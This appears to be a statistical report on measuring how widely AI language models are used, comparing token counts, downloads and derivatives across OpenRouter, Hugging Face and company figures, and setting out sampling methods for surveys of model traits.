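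Combining the companies' figures is also risky. Interconnects converts OpenAI's 100 billion words a day to about 4 trillion tokens a month, roughly half of Google's total for April 2024. But OpenAI's figure counts text its models generated, while Google's counts tokens processed, which probably includes what the models read. Where a company reports only a total, Thompson assumes three tokens of input for each token of output. At that ratio, OpenAI's models processed about 16 trillion tokens a month, well above Google's 9.7 trillion, so which company ranks higher depends on how OpenAI's figure is converted.

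Thompson's ratio is doubtful. It implies that 25% of tokens are output, but on OpenRouter in late 2025 the share was about 6%. Using the wrong ratio to estimate output from total tokens would give a figure off by a factor of about four.

User counts have a similar problem. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that OpenAI counts weekly users while its competitors count monthly ones, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also uses it that month, so it must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users. That is more than the 1 billion Google reported for the Gemini app in August 2026, but the size of the gap is unknown.

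Even a correct ranking by users may not match a ranking by tokens. In October 2025, Barclays analysts estimated that OpenAI processed more than twice as many consumer tokens as Google's Gemini, but that Google processed the most overall "by a wide margin", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. Google can lead overall because its total includes the AI summaries in its search results, which reach people who may never open a chat app.

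### Tokens as a measure of computation

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort, not use or practical value. Its main evidence is an analysis that found Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can reason before it answers, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version.

A company's token total can jump when it moves a small share of its requests to such a model. Suppose 10% of requests move to a model that uses 17 times as many tokens per request, and the other 90% stay where they were. The total becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 17 = 2.6 times what it was, with the same number of requests. Some of the growth in Google's total during 2025 probably came from changes like this.

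The argument is weaker for the following year. Google's token total grew by a factor of 6.7 between May 2025 and May 2026. Over the same period, daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold, and its monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million, according to Pichai. The app is only one of Google's products, so requests to the others may have become longer, but its growth suggests that people were using the models much more.

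Token counts can also understate how many people see a model's output. Interconnects suggests that Google generates a search summary once and shows it to thousands of people. If so, the total includes the summary's tokens only once, however many people read it.

Whether any of this is a problem depends on the survey's purpose. A researcher studying electricity use should keep the reasoning tokens because they reflect computation, although each token takes more computing on a large model than on a small one. Requests or users would be a better measure of what people encounter, if the company published them by model.

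### How much does OpenRouter cover?

Coverage is the fraction of all relevant use that a data source captures. Sacra estimated that OpenRouter was processing about 250 trillion tokens a month in mid-2026. Google's total in May was 3,200 trillion, so OpenRouter processed about 8% as many tokens as Google alone.

This 8% isn't a true coverage figure, because the two totals overlap and neither contains the other. OpenRouter passes some requests to Google's models, so those tokens could appear in both totals, but its requests to DeepSeek's models don't appear in Google's. The two companies may also count images and video differently. Sacra's figure is an outside estimate, while Google reported its own.

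The answer also depends on the target population. Adding up the published totals gives a rough upper limit on OpenRouter's coverage of several populations:

| Use included | Trillion tokens a month | OpenRouter's 250 trillion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's and OpenAI's APIs | 1,469 | 15–17% |
| All of Google | 3,200 | 7–8% |
| All of Google and OpenAI's API | 3,848 | 6% |
| The same, plus all use in China | 8,048 | 3% |

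The higher figure in each range assumes that all of OpenRouter's tokens also appear in the other totals, and the lower figure assumes that none do. The March 2026 Chinese total of 140 trillion tokens a day comes from Thompson's compilation of company statements and press reports. He warns that Chinese figures are less certain than American ones.

Even 3% is probably too high for worldwide use. The last row leaves out ChatGPT itself, direct use of Claude and everything people run on their own machines. The OpenAI and Chinese totals are also from March and had probably grown by midyear.

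Coverage can change within months, so an estimate of it needs two totals from the same month. OpenRouter recorded 188 trillion tokens in the week of 19–25 October 2026. That rate gives about 806 trillion in 30 days, more than three times Sacra's estimate for mid-2026. Dividing the 30-day figure by Google's total for May gives 25%. But if Google's total kept growing sevenfold a year, it would have been about 7,200 trillion by October, and the ratio would be 11%.

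Low coverage matters because the missing use can be very different from the use that is counted. Chinese models had just over half of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, according to Sacra. Adding Google's total reduces the Chinese share to about 4%, assuming that the total covers only Google's own models. Adding the Chinese total as well raises the share to about 56%, assuming that Chinese models processed nearly all of it. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the world share, and the last is close to OpenRouter's only because two very large omissions happen to cancel out.

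Published data can also leave out some use that a router records. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open-weight models each month. In their data, Meta's share of tokens falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The zero means that no Meta model was in the top ten, though people may still have been using several of them. Meta's Llama models were still the basis for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026.

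### Use that leaves no public trace

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, public data show at most its downloads.

Researchers can observe a little of this use by scanning the internet for servers that run Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. If the owner has left a server open to outside requests, the scanner can retrieve a list of its installed models. The list doesn't show how much each model is used, so a model that answers a million questions a day counts the same as one that its owner tried once. The scan also misses every server behind a firewall, which probably includes most business use. The results therefore probably overrepresent hobbyists, careless administrators and the small models that run on cheap hardware. Repeated scans can also count one machine several times if its internet address changes.

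The use of models on phones and laptops is even harder to observe. Thompson says use on devices is largely uncounted, including use of the models that Apple and Samsung build into their phones. Google's Gemma models are small enough to run on such devices, and people had downloaded them more than 900 million times by July 2026, according to Pichai. Gemma 4, which came out in April, accounted for more than 300 million of those downloads. Download counts don't measure how many people ran the models or how often.

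The Gemma figure suggests that Hugging Face's public counts miss many downloads. Lambert and Brand counted 723 million downloads of American models up to March 2026, including 476 million of Llama. That leaves at most 247 million for Gemma and every other American model. Google's figures imply about 600 million downloads of Gemma versions older than Gemma 4. Some of these will date from after March, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Google may be counting downloads from other sites, copies that other people converted, or specialised models that Lambert and Brand leave out.

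One of those other sites is ModelScope, which Lambert and Brand say may account for substantial traffic. They say exact numbers are impossible because the distribution of open-weight models is fragmented, but that the main trends and the relative positions of models "largely hold" outside the use they track. They offer no measurement of ModelScope to support this. The assumption is especially risky for Chinese models, since users in China can't reach Hugging Face.

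Companies may also never upload the models they fine-tune. A bank that trains an open-weight model on its customers' letters has good reason to keep the result private. A survey might count the base model's download, but it couldn't test how the bank's version behaves.

AI companies are heavy users of their own models. Google's internal developer tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than 3 trillion a day in May, according to Pichai. The May rate comes to about 90 trillion a month, more than a third of Sacra's estimate for all of OpenRouter. Some of this use may involve models that outsiders can't try. Google's staff were using Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, and the company was still testing it in July.

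A few people can account for a lot of this use. Thompson lists one OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, equal to about 0.24% of OpenRouter's monthly traffic in mid-2026. Public figures can also leave out large customers' use. According to the same list, Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens of Anthropic's Claude in 30 days, equal to about a quarter of OpenRouter's monthly traffic from all its customers.

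Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much computing never reaches customers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27%) on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's stock market filing that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split, but training probably took most of it. If staff use of Claude accounted for only a tenth, it would have cost about a quarter as much as serving every paying customer.

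Tom's Hardware also estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million. At that upper estimate, free users accounted for about a fifth of the computing that served Claude's outside users. Thompson estimates Anthropic's token use from revenue, and he acknowledges that this method tends to undercount free use.

### Worst-case bounds

A researcher can calculate how far the missing use could move a result without knowing anything about it. Write c for the source's coverage, p for the prevalence of the trait in the use it observes, and q for the prevalence in the rest. The overall prevalence is:

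P = cp + (1 − c)q

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, P must lie in this range:

cp ≤ P ≤ cp + (1 − c)

If a router covers 8% of use and half of its tokens go to models with the trait, the overall prevalence could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. The lower limit (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04) applies if none of the remaining use goes to such models, and the upper limit (0.04 + 0.92 = 0.96) applies if all of it does. With coverage of 3%, the range is 1.5% to 98.5%.

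The range is always 1 − c wide, so its width depends only on the router's share of all use, not on p or on how many tokens the router records. To get a range 10 percentage points wide, a source would have to cover 90% of use. If coverage is uncertain, the researcher should use the lowest plausible value, because the resulting range contains the ranges for all higher values.

Narrowing the range requires information or assumptions about q. One option is to assume that the prevalence in the missing use differs from the router's by no more than some amount d, which gives:

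p − (1 − c)d ≤ P ≤ p + (1 − c)d

If d is 10 percentage points, the range shrinks from 4–96% to about 41–59%. Lambert and Brand make an assumption of this kind when they claim that the relative positions of models hold outside the use they track, but they don't put a number on it. The mismatch between tokens and downloads for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash suggests that d can be large.

Sometimes a researcher knows only whether the trait is more or less common outside the router. If it is less common there, the upper limit falls to the router's own figure, and the range becomes 4–50%. Open-weight models may not meet this condition. Much of the missing use is of closed models, such as Gemini and those behind ChatGPT, but nearly all the models that people run on their own servers are open-weight. The condition therefore fails if there is enough self-hosting, which nobody can observe well.

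Provider totals are more useful for narrowing this range than as weights. Suppose one company handles 40% of all use, none of it through the router, and all of its models have the trait. The lower limit rises from 4% to 44%, while the upper limit stays at 96%. If none of its models have the trait, the range is 4–56%. The researcher needs to know only the company's share of all use, provided the trait doesn't vary among its models.

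A small random sample of the missing use would help more than any of these assumptions. With 100 randomly chosen units, the researcher could estimate q to within about 10 percentage points, and so the overall prevalence to within about 9. Drawing that sample is difficult because nobody has a list of all the private servers, phones and company accounts on which people use models. Asking a random sample of people and companies which models they run would capture some of this use, but many people don't know which model is behind the product they use.

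## How far apart are the results under different weights?

Published estimates of the share held by Chinese models range from 13.0% to 72.7%. The six estimates in this table all come from Hugging Face or OpenRouter data.

| Chinese share | Unit | Population | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% (open-weight models only) | Tokens, average of weekly shares | All models on OpenRouter, including closed ones | November 2024 to November 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues |
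| 17.1% | Downloads, at most one per user per day | Models of every kind on Hugging Face, created in the previous year | August 2024 to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues |
| 41% | Downloads | Models on Hugging Face, selection not stated | "Past year", as of March 2026 | Hugging Face |
| About 56% | Cumulative downloads (1.15 of 2.04 billion) | About 1,500 selected language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
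| 70% | New derivatives, each counted once | Derivatives of those selected models | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 72.7% | Tokens | The ten most used open-weight models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |

The researchers define "Chinese" in similar ways. Longpre and colleagues use the location of the developer's headquarters, as do Lambert and Brand. Aubakirova and colleagues use the main place of development and include Taiwan and Hong Kong. Most of the differences between their results therefore come from the choice of models, the date and the weight.

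### The choice of models

Leaving out closed models raises the Chinese share of OpenRouter's tokens from 13.0% to about 49%. Calculating the share from total tokens for the ten largest open-weight developers, instead of from average weekly shares, gives 69%, within four percentage points of the 72.7% for January 2026.

News reports often leave out which models a share covers. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) describes the 61% for February as a share of total tokens. But BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* gives Chinese models 7.36 trillion of the router's 20.4 trillion tokens for 16–22 March, or 36%. The Chinese count had just risen 56.9% in a week, so a real fall from 61% seems unlikely. The 61% is probably a share of the top-ranked models' tokens. If the 7.36 trillion also covers only top-ranked models, the true Chinese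 share in March was above 36%.

Each country's share of downloads depends heavily on how researchers treat developers with no assigned country. Longpre and colleagues assign no country to individual users, to protect their privacy, or to online and international groups. Together, these developers had 57.6% of downloads of recent models. Leaving them out raises the Chinese share from 17.1% to 40% and the American share from 15.8% to 37%.

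These adjusted shares are close to Hugging Face's 41% for Chinese models. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that figure to February 2025 to February 2026 and gives American models 36.5%. Together these make 77.5%, yet Hugging Face also reports that developers without a clear country have about half of all-time downloads. Hugging Face may have left those developers out of the 41%. It may also have used raw download counts, where their share could be smaller.

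Some of the models not assigned to a country also come from China. The group lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of recent downloads, and Longpre and colleagues class it as international or online. Crediting its downloads to the original developers would move part of that share to China.

Lambert and Brand don't have this problem, because they select models from known organisations and assign each one to China, the United States or Europe.

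### The date

In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models' share of cumulative downloads rose from 29% in March 2025 to 56% a year later. Cumulative totals change slowly because they include every download since November 2023. Chinese models received 62% of the downloads added during that year.

The dates explain part of the gap between this 56% and the 17.1% that Longpre and colleagues found. At the end of July 2025, near the end of the data Longpre and colleagues used, Chinese models led American ones by only 23 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's count. European models had at least 65 million, more than that lead, so the Chinese share was below half. The later date accounts for at least 6 of the 39 points in the gap. Leaving out models without a country accounts for another 23. The remaining 10 or so could come from Lambert and Brand's narrower choice of models, their inclusion of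 older ones and their counting of repeated downloads.

Token shares have changed even faster. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) follows the nine developers with the most tokens, including developers of closed models. Chinese developers' share of those tokens rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026. Leaving out closed models from the earlier data made about as much difference as this 37-point rise.

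Token shares from a single week can be misleading. The consultancy Sinolytics reports that free access to models from Tencent and Nvidia helped push weekly token volume up by about 150%. If those models received all the extra tokens and people used the other models as much as before, each other model's share fell by about 60% that week.

### The weight

Lambert and Brand's figures for early 2026 allow the closest comparison of weights because they all cover prominent open-weight language models. In February, Alibaba's Qwen had 153.6 million downloads and eight other leading developers had 71.2 million combined, so Chinese models had at least 68% of the nine developers' downloads. Chinese models also had 70% of new derivatives that month and 72.7% of top-ten tokens in January.

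When the dates and models are similar, changing the weight seems to move the Chinese share by only a few percentage points. This comparison is rough, though. Qwen released a new series in February, and in December it had only 59% of downloads in a similar group of nine developers. The December group also leaves out Google, and the February group may too.

### Which developers lead?

The three weights give similar shares for Chinese models, but the leading Chinese developers differ. Qwen had 82% of downloads of Chinese models by March 2026. Chinese models made up 70% of new derivatives, and Qwen accounted for 69 of those percentage points. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had 72.7% of usage, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi together accounted for 58.3 of those points.

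These weights would therefore all give similar results in a survey of country of origin, but different results in a survey of model size. The leading DeepSeek and Xiaomi models have hundreds of billions of parameters, while Qwen's most downloaded models have fewer than 10 billion.

| Developer | Downloads of selected models | OpenRouter tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 | Share of top-ten open-weight tokens, January 2026 |
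|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942.1 million (March 2026) | 5.59 trillion | not reported |
| Meta | 476.0 million (March 2026) | 3.96 trillion | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million (January 2026) | 14.37 trillion | 31.1% |
| Mistral AI | 124.3 million (January 2026) | 2.92 trillion | not reported |
| OpenAI (open-weight models) | 79.0 million (since July 2025) | 1.65 trillion | not reported |
| Xiaomi | not reported | below the top ten | 27.2% |

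DeepSeek had 2.6 times as many tokens as Qwen but only about a seventh as many downloads. Model size probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with at least 250 billion parameters, while Qwen has 44% among models below 10 billion. These smaller models make up about three-quarters of all the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Few people own hardware that can run a very large model, so most people use hosted versions of these models, which add little to download counts.

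The ranking also depends on how researchers count downloads. Longpre and colleagues put DeepSeek ahead, with 9.6% of recent downloads compared with Qwen's 4.6%. The date can't explain DeepSeek's lead, because Qwen already had 325 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's data by September 2025, far more than DeepSeek had the following January.

Counting only one download per user per day is a more likely explanation, since software often loads small models repeatedly. Repackaging also lowers Qwen's share. One converted copy of a small Qwen model, uploaded by another account, had 0.9% of recent downloads, about a fifth as many as all of Qwen's own uploads received together.

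Qwen has many more derivatives than Meta, but the size of its lead depends on the period counted. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta in total by summer 2026. Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February and Meta for 11%, a ratio of more than six to one.

Qwen's lasting lead in derivatives probably began after June 2024. Lambert and Brand say that Qwen became developers' first choice as a base model "as early as June 2024", but they also say that an outlier in that month's data was mostly spam and that Meta reached its largest lead in the second half of 2024.

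### How a top-ten list can hide a developer

No Meta model was in the top ten by token share from August 2025 onwards, although Meta was second in cumulative downloads. A top-ten list of individual models can leave out a developer whose use is spread over several models.

Suppose developer A has one model with 30% of all open-weight tokens, and developer B has six models with 2.5% each. The ten most used models together have 75%, and the tenth has 3%. If only those ten are counted, A's share rises from 30% to 40% because the total is smaller, and B's falls from 15% to zero because none of its models is in the top ten.

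If all of B's customers switched to its newest model, that model would enter the list with 15% of all tokens and replace the model in tenth place. B's reported share would rise from zero to 17% without any increase in use.

The published shares only loosely limit how much use Meta's models could have had outside the top ten. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had 27.2% of top-ten tokens in January 2026, within weeks of its release. If it filled only one place on the list, the other nine models shared 72.8%, so the tenth had at most 8.1%. Several Meta models could each have had slightly less use than the tenth model without appearing on the list.

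Meta was the third-largest open-weight developer on OpenRouter over the year to November 2025, with 3.96 trillion tokens. That total includes early months when its models were popular, so it doesn't show how much use remained after August. Lambert and Brand write that Meta has "collapsed on inference platforms", meaning services that run models for customers. Their data show that Meta fell out of the top ten, but don't show how far it fell.

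The cut-off affects Xiaomi less, because use of its models was concentrated in one. Removing MiMo-V2-Flash from the January list would lower the Chinese share from 72.7% to 62.5%. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that a later Xiaomi model had the most tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026.

### How large is a typical model?

Estimates of typical model size can also depend on whether they use the mean or the median. According to Longpre and colleagues, the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million. From 2023 to 2025, the mean grew 25-fold, while the median grew by about a quarter.

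A small share of downloads going to very large models can produce a gap like this. If a model with 400 million parameters gets 97% of downloads and one with 671 billion gets 3%, the mean is 20.5 billion and the median is 400 million. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, received 2.8% of downloads among recently created models. That share alone would add 18.8 billion to the mean. Its share of all downloads in 2025 may have been smaller, but one or two models could still account for most of the increase.

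The results also depend on which models are counted. According to theCUBE Research, among Hugging Face models that declare their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads. In Lambert and Brand's data, the same size class has at most about 21%. They leave out the small embedding models and classifiers that people download in large numbers.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that users may be more than a year behind developers in adopting larger models, which would explain why newly created models are larger on average than downloaded ones. But the average for created models counts every upload equally, including copies. Thirty re-uploads of DeepSeek-R1 among 1,000 new uploads would add about 20 billion parameters to the mean, even if nobody had trained a new large model. The median would be a better test, and they find that it has grown far more slowly than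 the mean.

Weighting by token use on OpenRouter makes the typical model look larger than a count of the models available there does. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the number of open-weight models on OpenRouter grew in every size class, but that those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost token share to larger ones. Weighting by downloads has the opposite effect, making the typical model look smaller than a count of uploads does.

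### Which source is more reliable?

Longpre and colleagues call their filtered downloads "by far the most reliable metric" of adoption. They object that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users, and that its figures favour models whose developers offer no direct service. Lambert and Brand use both downloads and OpenRouter data, and consider them strongly correlated, with the same trends. Neither paper gives a figure for the correlation.

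The table of developers allows a rough test of Lambert and Brand's claim. Across the five developers with figures for both, the correlation between downloads and tokens is about −0.06, or almost no linear relationship. Without DeepSeek, it rises to 0.96. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the developers, is 0.7 with DeepSeek included. Five developers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the dates don't match exactly, but downloads seem to predict token use well for most of these developers and very badly for DeepSeek, which has the most tokens.

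Lambert and Brand's claim about trends has better support. Chinese models' share of downloads, derivatives and tokens rose, and they overtook American models in both downloads and tokens in the summer of 2025. But this doesn't show that one measure can replace another. If Chinese models' share of downloads rose from 20% to 30% to 40% while their share of tokens rose from 40% to 60% to 80%, the two would correlate perfectly, yet the download share would always be half the token share. Two shares that rise over the same period will correlate strongly even if they rise for different reasons.

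Longpre and colleagues rightly object that OpenRouter has a limited set of users, since it handles only a few percent of all use. Their claim that it favours models without a direct service is weaker, because two Claude models were among the most used in the OpenRouter data that Aubakirova and colleagues analysed, even though Anthropic sells direct access to Claude.

DeepSeek also leads Qwen in both the filtered downloads (by a factor of 2.1) and OpenRouter's tokens (by 2.6), whereas Qwen is far ahead in Lambert and Brand's download counts. This agreement is some evidence that filtering brings downloads closer to actual use, but it also makes OpenRouter look more credible than Longpre and colleagues suggest. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, saying that download data are better for broad trends and relative popularity than for precise measurements. The version on the review site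 OpenReview also describes its subject more narrowly, as "download-based concentration dynamics".

Minevich, by contrast, overstates how representative OpenRouter is when he compares it to Nielsen's television ratings. Nielsen recruits households to represent a wider audience, while OpenRouter records whoever chooses to become a customer.

OpenRouter's data are better evidence than downloads for large open-weight models that people use through hosting companies, as Xiaomi's rise shows. Downloads are better evidence for small models that people run themselves, because OpenRouter records none of that use.

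## How should a survey choose its population and draw its sample?

A researcher should first decide what question the survey will answer, because that determines which models or uses belong in the target population and how much each should count. Few researchers can test hundreds of thousands of models, so most have to draw a sample. They can scale the sample's results up to the population only if they know how likely each model was to be selected.

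### Matching the population to the question

| Question | Target population | Weight of each model |
|---|---|---|
| What do developers publish? | All uploads | 1 |
| What do developers build on? | Public derivatives, or downloads limited to one per user per day | Number of derivatives or limited downloads |
| What do people encounter? | Users, or the requests they send | Number of users or requests |
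| How much text do models produce? | All text that models write | Output tokens |
| Does any available model have a rare, dangerous trait? | Every model that people can obtain | None |

Uploads suit questions about publishing because each one records a developer's choices.

A public derivative is direct evidence that someone built on a model, but many companies keep their derivatives private. Download counts include those companies, but also many people who only run the model. It makes sense to report both counts, since they have different errors.

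Token counts are a poor measure of what people encounter. The 100-step agent session described earlier used as many tokens as about 15,000 short chats, but only one developer saw the result. Weighting by users can also give very different results from weighting by requests. If 1% of users send half of all requests, and they all use a model that never refuses, that model gets 1% of the weight in a survey weighted by users and 50% in one weighted by requests.

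Tokens are the right unit for questions about the volume of machine-written text, such as how much of it carries a hidden watermark. The researcher should count only output tokens, which are a small fraction of the total on OpenRouter.

A search for a rare, dangerous trait should cover every available model, including those on smaller hubs, because weighting by use would hide obscure copies that have the trait.

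Researchers who study websites face a similar choice of unit. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) used records from several hundred million users of Google's Chrome browser who had agreed to share them. On Windows computers, Google had the most page loads in 44 of the 45 countries studied, but people spent the most time on YouTube in 40 of them. The lists of the 10,000 most popular sites by page loads and by time spent overlapped by only about 65–75%.

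### Drawing models with known chances

In a probability sample, every model in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. *On the Theory of Sampling from Finite Populations* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1943) showed how to sample units in proportion to their size and correct for the unequal chances. That method can draw the same unit more than once. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) extended the idea to samples without repeats. Their estimator divides each unit's value by its chance of selection, so a model with a 1 in 8,000 chance stands for 8,000 models.

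Write π(i) for the chance that model i enters the sample and u(i) for its usage weight, such as its downloads. The estimated prevalence is:

P = Σ [u(i)x(i)/π(i)] / Σ [u(i)/π(i)]

Both sums cover only the sampled models. The formula is the weighted prevalence from the start of the report, with u(i)/π(i) as the weight. The usage weight u(i) depends on the question, and dividing by π(i) corrects for how the researcher drew the sample. The researcher can therefore use one set of test results to answer questions about both uploads and downloads by changing only u(i).

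The correction works because a model with a 1% chance of selection appears in about 1% of possible samples and counts 100 times when it does. Its average contribution to each sum across all possible samples therefore equals its true value. The ratio of the two sums can still be slightly biased, but the bias is usually small in a large sample.

If the researcher samples models in proportion to their downloads, u(i)/π(i) is the same for every model, and the download-weighted prevalence is the fraction of draws that select a model with the trait. Very popular models need special treatment because they can be drawn repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1 had 2.8% of downloads among recently created models, so 300 draws from that group would select it 8.4 times on average. The researcher can count it once for each draw, as Hansen and Hurwitz's method allows, or always include it and sample from the remaining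 models.

Laufer and colleagues used sampling in proportion to size to estimate the average similarity between sibling models on Hugging Face. There were about 120 million pairs of siblings, too many to compare one by one, so they sampled parents in proportion to the number of sibling pairs each one had.

### A survey of 300 models

Suppose a hub has 800,200 models, and the 200 most downloaded (the head) account for half of all downloads. A researcher tests all 200 and 100 chosen at random from the other 800,000 (the tail).

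| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the hub | 200 | 800,000 |
| Models tested | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 1 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Tested models with the trait | 20 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Estimated models with the trait | 20 | 240,000 |

The prevalence by uploads is 240,020 out of 800,200, or almost exactly 30%, because the head barely affects it. By downloads, each group has half the weight, so the prevalence is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

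The head adds no sampling error because the researcher tested all of it. For the tail, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 9 points. A simple random sample of 300 from the whole hub would reduce the margin for the upload-weighted estimate to about 5 points, but it would have only a 7% chance of including any of the 200 models that account for half of downloads.

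The 20% figure also assumes that the trait is equally common among the more and less downloaded models in the tail. The sample is too small to test this well. If 10,000 of the 800,000 tail models have nearly all of the tail's downloads, a random sample of 100 will include only about one of them on average, and none 28% of the time.

A better design would test 50 of those 10,000 models and 50 of the other 790,000. The download-weighted result would then rest on 50 relevant models instead of one or two. The margin of error for the upload-weighted result would widen from 9 points to about 12.5, because only 50 tests would cover almost all of the hub.

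Even if none of the 100 tail models tested has the trait, it may be fairly common in the tail. If 3% of the tail had it, the chance of missing it in all 100 tests would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3% of the tail, or 24,000 models.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a much rarer trait. If only 100 of the 800,000 models had the trait, the researcher would have to test about 24,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. It would be more efficient to screen the whole list with a quick check, such as searching names and model cards for words like "uncensored", and then test every flagged model. Testing a random sample of the unflagged models would show roughly how many the screen misses.

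Testing errors also matter when each sampled model represents thousands. One false positive among the 100 tail models would add 8,000 models to the estimate.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with the effective sample size:

n(eff) = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the full weight, u(i)/π(i). If the sampled values are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted mean has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)², and the plain mean of n such values has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives Kish's formula.

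Suppose that one of the 100 tail models has 10,000 downloads and the other 99 have 100 each. The weights then give:

n(eff) = 19,900² / (10,000² + 99 × 100²) ≈ 3.9

When estimating prevalence weighted by downloads, the 100 tests are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. The tail's estimated prevalence changes by 50 percentage points depending on whether the most downloaded model has the trait. The same 100 models have equal weights in an estimate weighted by uploads, so the effective sample size is still 100.

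The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the trait and ignores any benefit from the design, such as testing a whole group. In the 300-model survey, the head's unequal downloads would lower the formula's result, even though the head has no sampling error. The researcher should therefore calculate each group's error separately and then combine the errors.

Data from the router AI Ping illustrate the formula for a list of popular models. Li and colleagues report a concentration index (the sum of the squared shares) of 0.202 for requests to 16 model families. Since the shares add up to 1, the effective number of families is 1/0.202, or about five. Li and colleagues also give a figure of 6.55 based on entropy, a measure that gives small families more influence.

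Neither number is a margin of error for those 16 families, because a researcher who tested all of them would know the request-weighted prevalence exactly, apart from errors in the tests or the shares. But the result would depend heavily on a few families, and the largest alone could change it by 32 percentage points.

The effective number affects precision if the researcher treats the 16 families as a sample from a wider group, such as the models people will use next year. With an effective size of five and a prevalence of 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. This figure assumes that the 16 families are like a random draw from the wider group, which is doubtful.

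Li and colleagues recommend reporting bootstrap intervals with such figures. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time to see how much it varies. The right unit to resample depends on the question. Resampling requests shows how precisely the data measure each family's share of demand. To estimate how common a trait is among models, the researcher should resample models or families, because a million requests to one model still provide only one example of a licence.

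### Models from the same family

Shared ancestry among sampled models can reduce precision further. Laufer and colleagues found that related models had more similar metadata than random pairs. A parent and child had the same listed task, such as translation or text generation, in 77% of cases. A researcher who has tested one derivative of a model may therefore learn little from testing another.

This isn't a problem for a researcher who draws individual models at random and wants only to describe the list they came from. Each draw is independent, however many relatives a model has. Precision falls if the researcher draws whole families, or uses the sample to predict the traits of models outside the list. The usual approximation is:

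n(eff) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of models tested in each family, and ρ is the correlation of the trait between members of the same family. If a researcher draws 20 families at random and tests five models in each, and ρ is 0.5, the 100 models have an effective size of 33. If family members always share the trait, the effective size is 20, the number of families. The losses from unequal weights and shared ancestry roughly multiply, so if unequal weights had already cut the effective size from 100 to 40, shared ancestry with a ρ of 0.5 would cut it to about 13.

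The 77% figure can't be used as ρ, because unrelated models often share a task too. For behaviours such as refusal, ρ could be quite different, and the researcher would need to test several members of each family to estimate it.

### A sample of popular models only

Longpre and colleagues used an annotated sample of 2,875 models to study traits such as training data and architecture. These models had 49.6% of all downloads. The sample combines 265 weekly top-200 lists, which have 53,000 places in total, so each model was listed for about 18 weeks on average.

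The paper calls this a stratified sample, which normally means a random draw within each group, but models were selected entirely by rank. Models that never reached the top 200 had no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that, since it would require dividing by a π(i) of zero. The sample is a complete list of one kind of popular model and gives no direct evidence about the other half of downloads.

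This limits the paper's finding that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads to 39.8%. If the sample accounted for 49.6% of downloads in both periods and nothing is known about the rest, the share among all downloads could have been anywhere from 39% to 90% in the earlier period and from 20% to 70% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the labels can't prove that the share fell across the whole hub. A fall is still more likely than not, because the share among unlabelled models would have to rise sharply to offset the fall in the sample.

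Annotators could settle most of this by also labelling 300 models from outside the sample, drawn at random in proportion to 2025 downloads. The margin of error for that year would then be about 3 points either way, and the work would grow by roughly a tenth. Researchers can also check how unusual the popular models are without labelling more models, because Longpre and colleagues have size and language data for the wider set.

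The paper's significance tests also need caution. Its table of changing traits includes only shifts that passed a chi-squared test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. One of these shifts is in LSTM and GRU networks, older designs that had 0.2% of downloads in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If each of the 2,875 models counted once, 0.2% would be about six models, far too few for such a small shift to pass the test. The researchers probably treated each download as a separate observation. With millions of downloads, almost any difference passes, even if it comes from one popular model.

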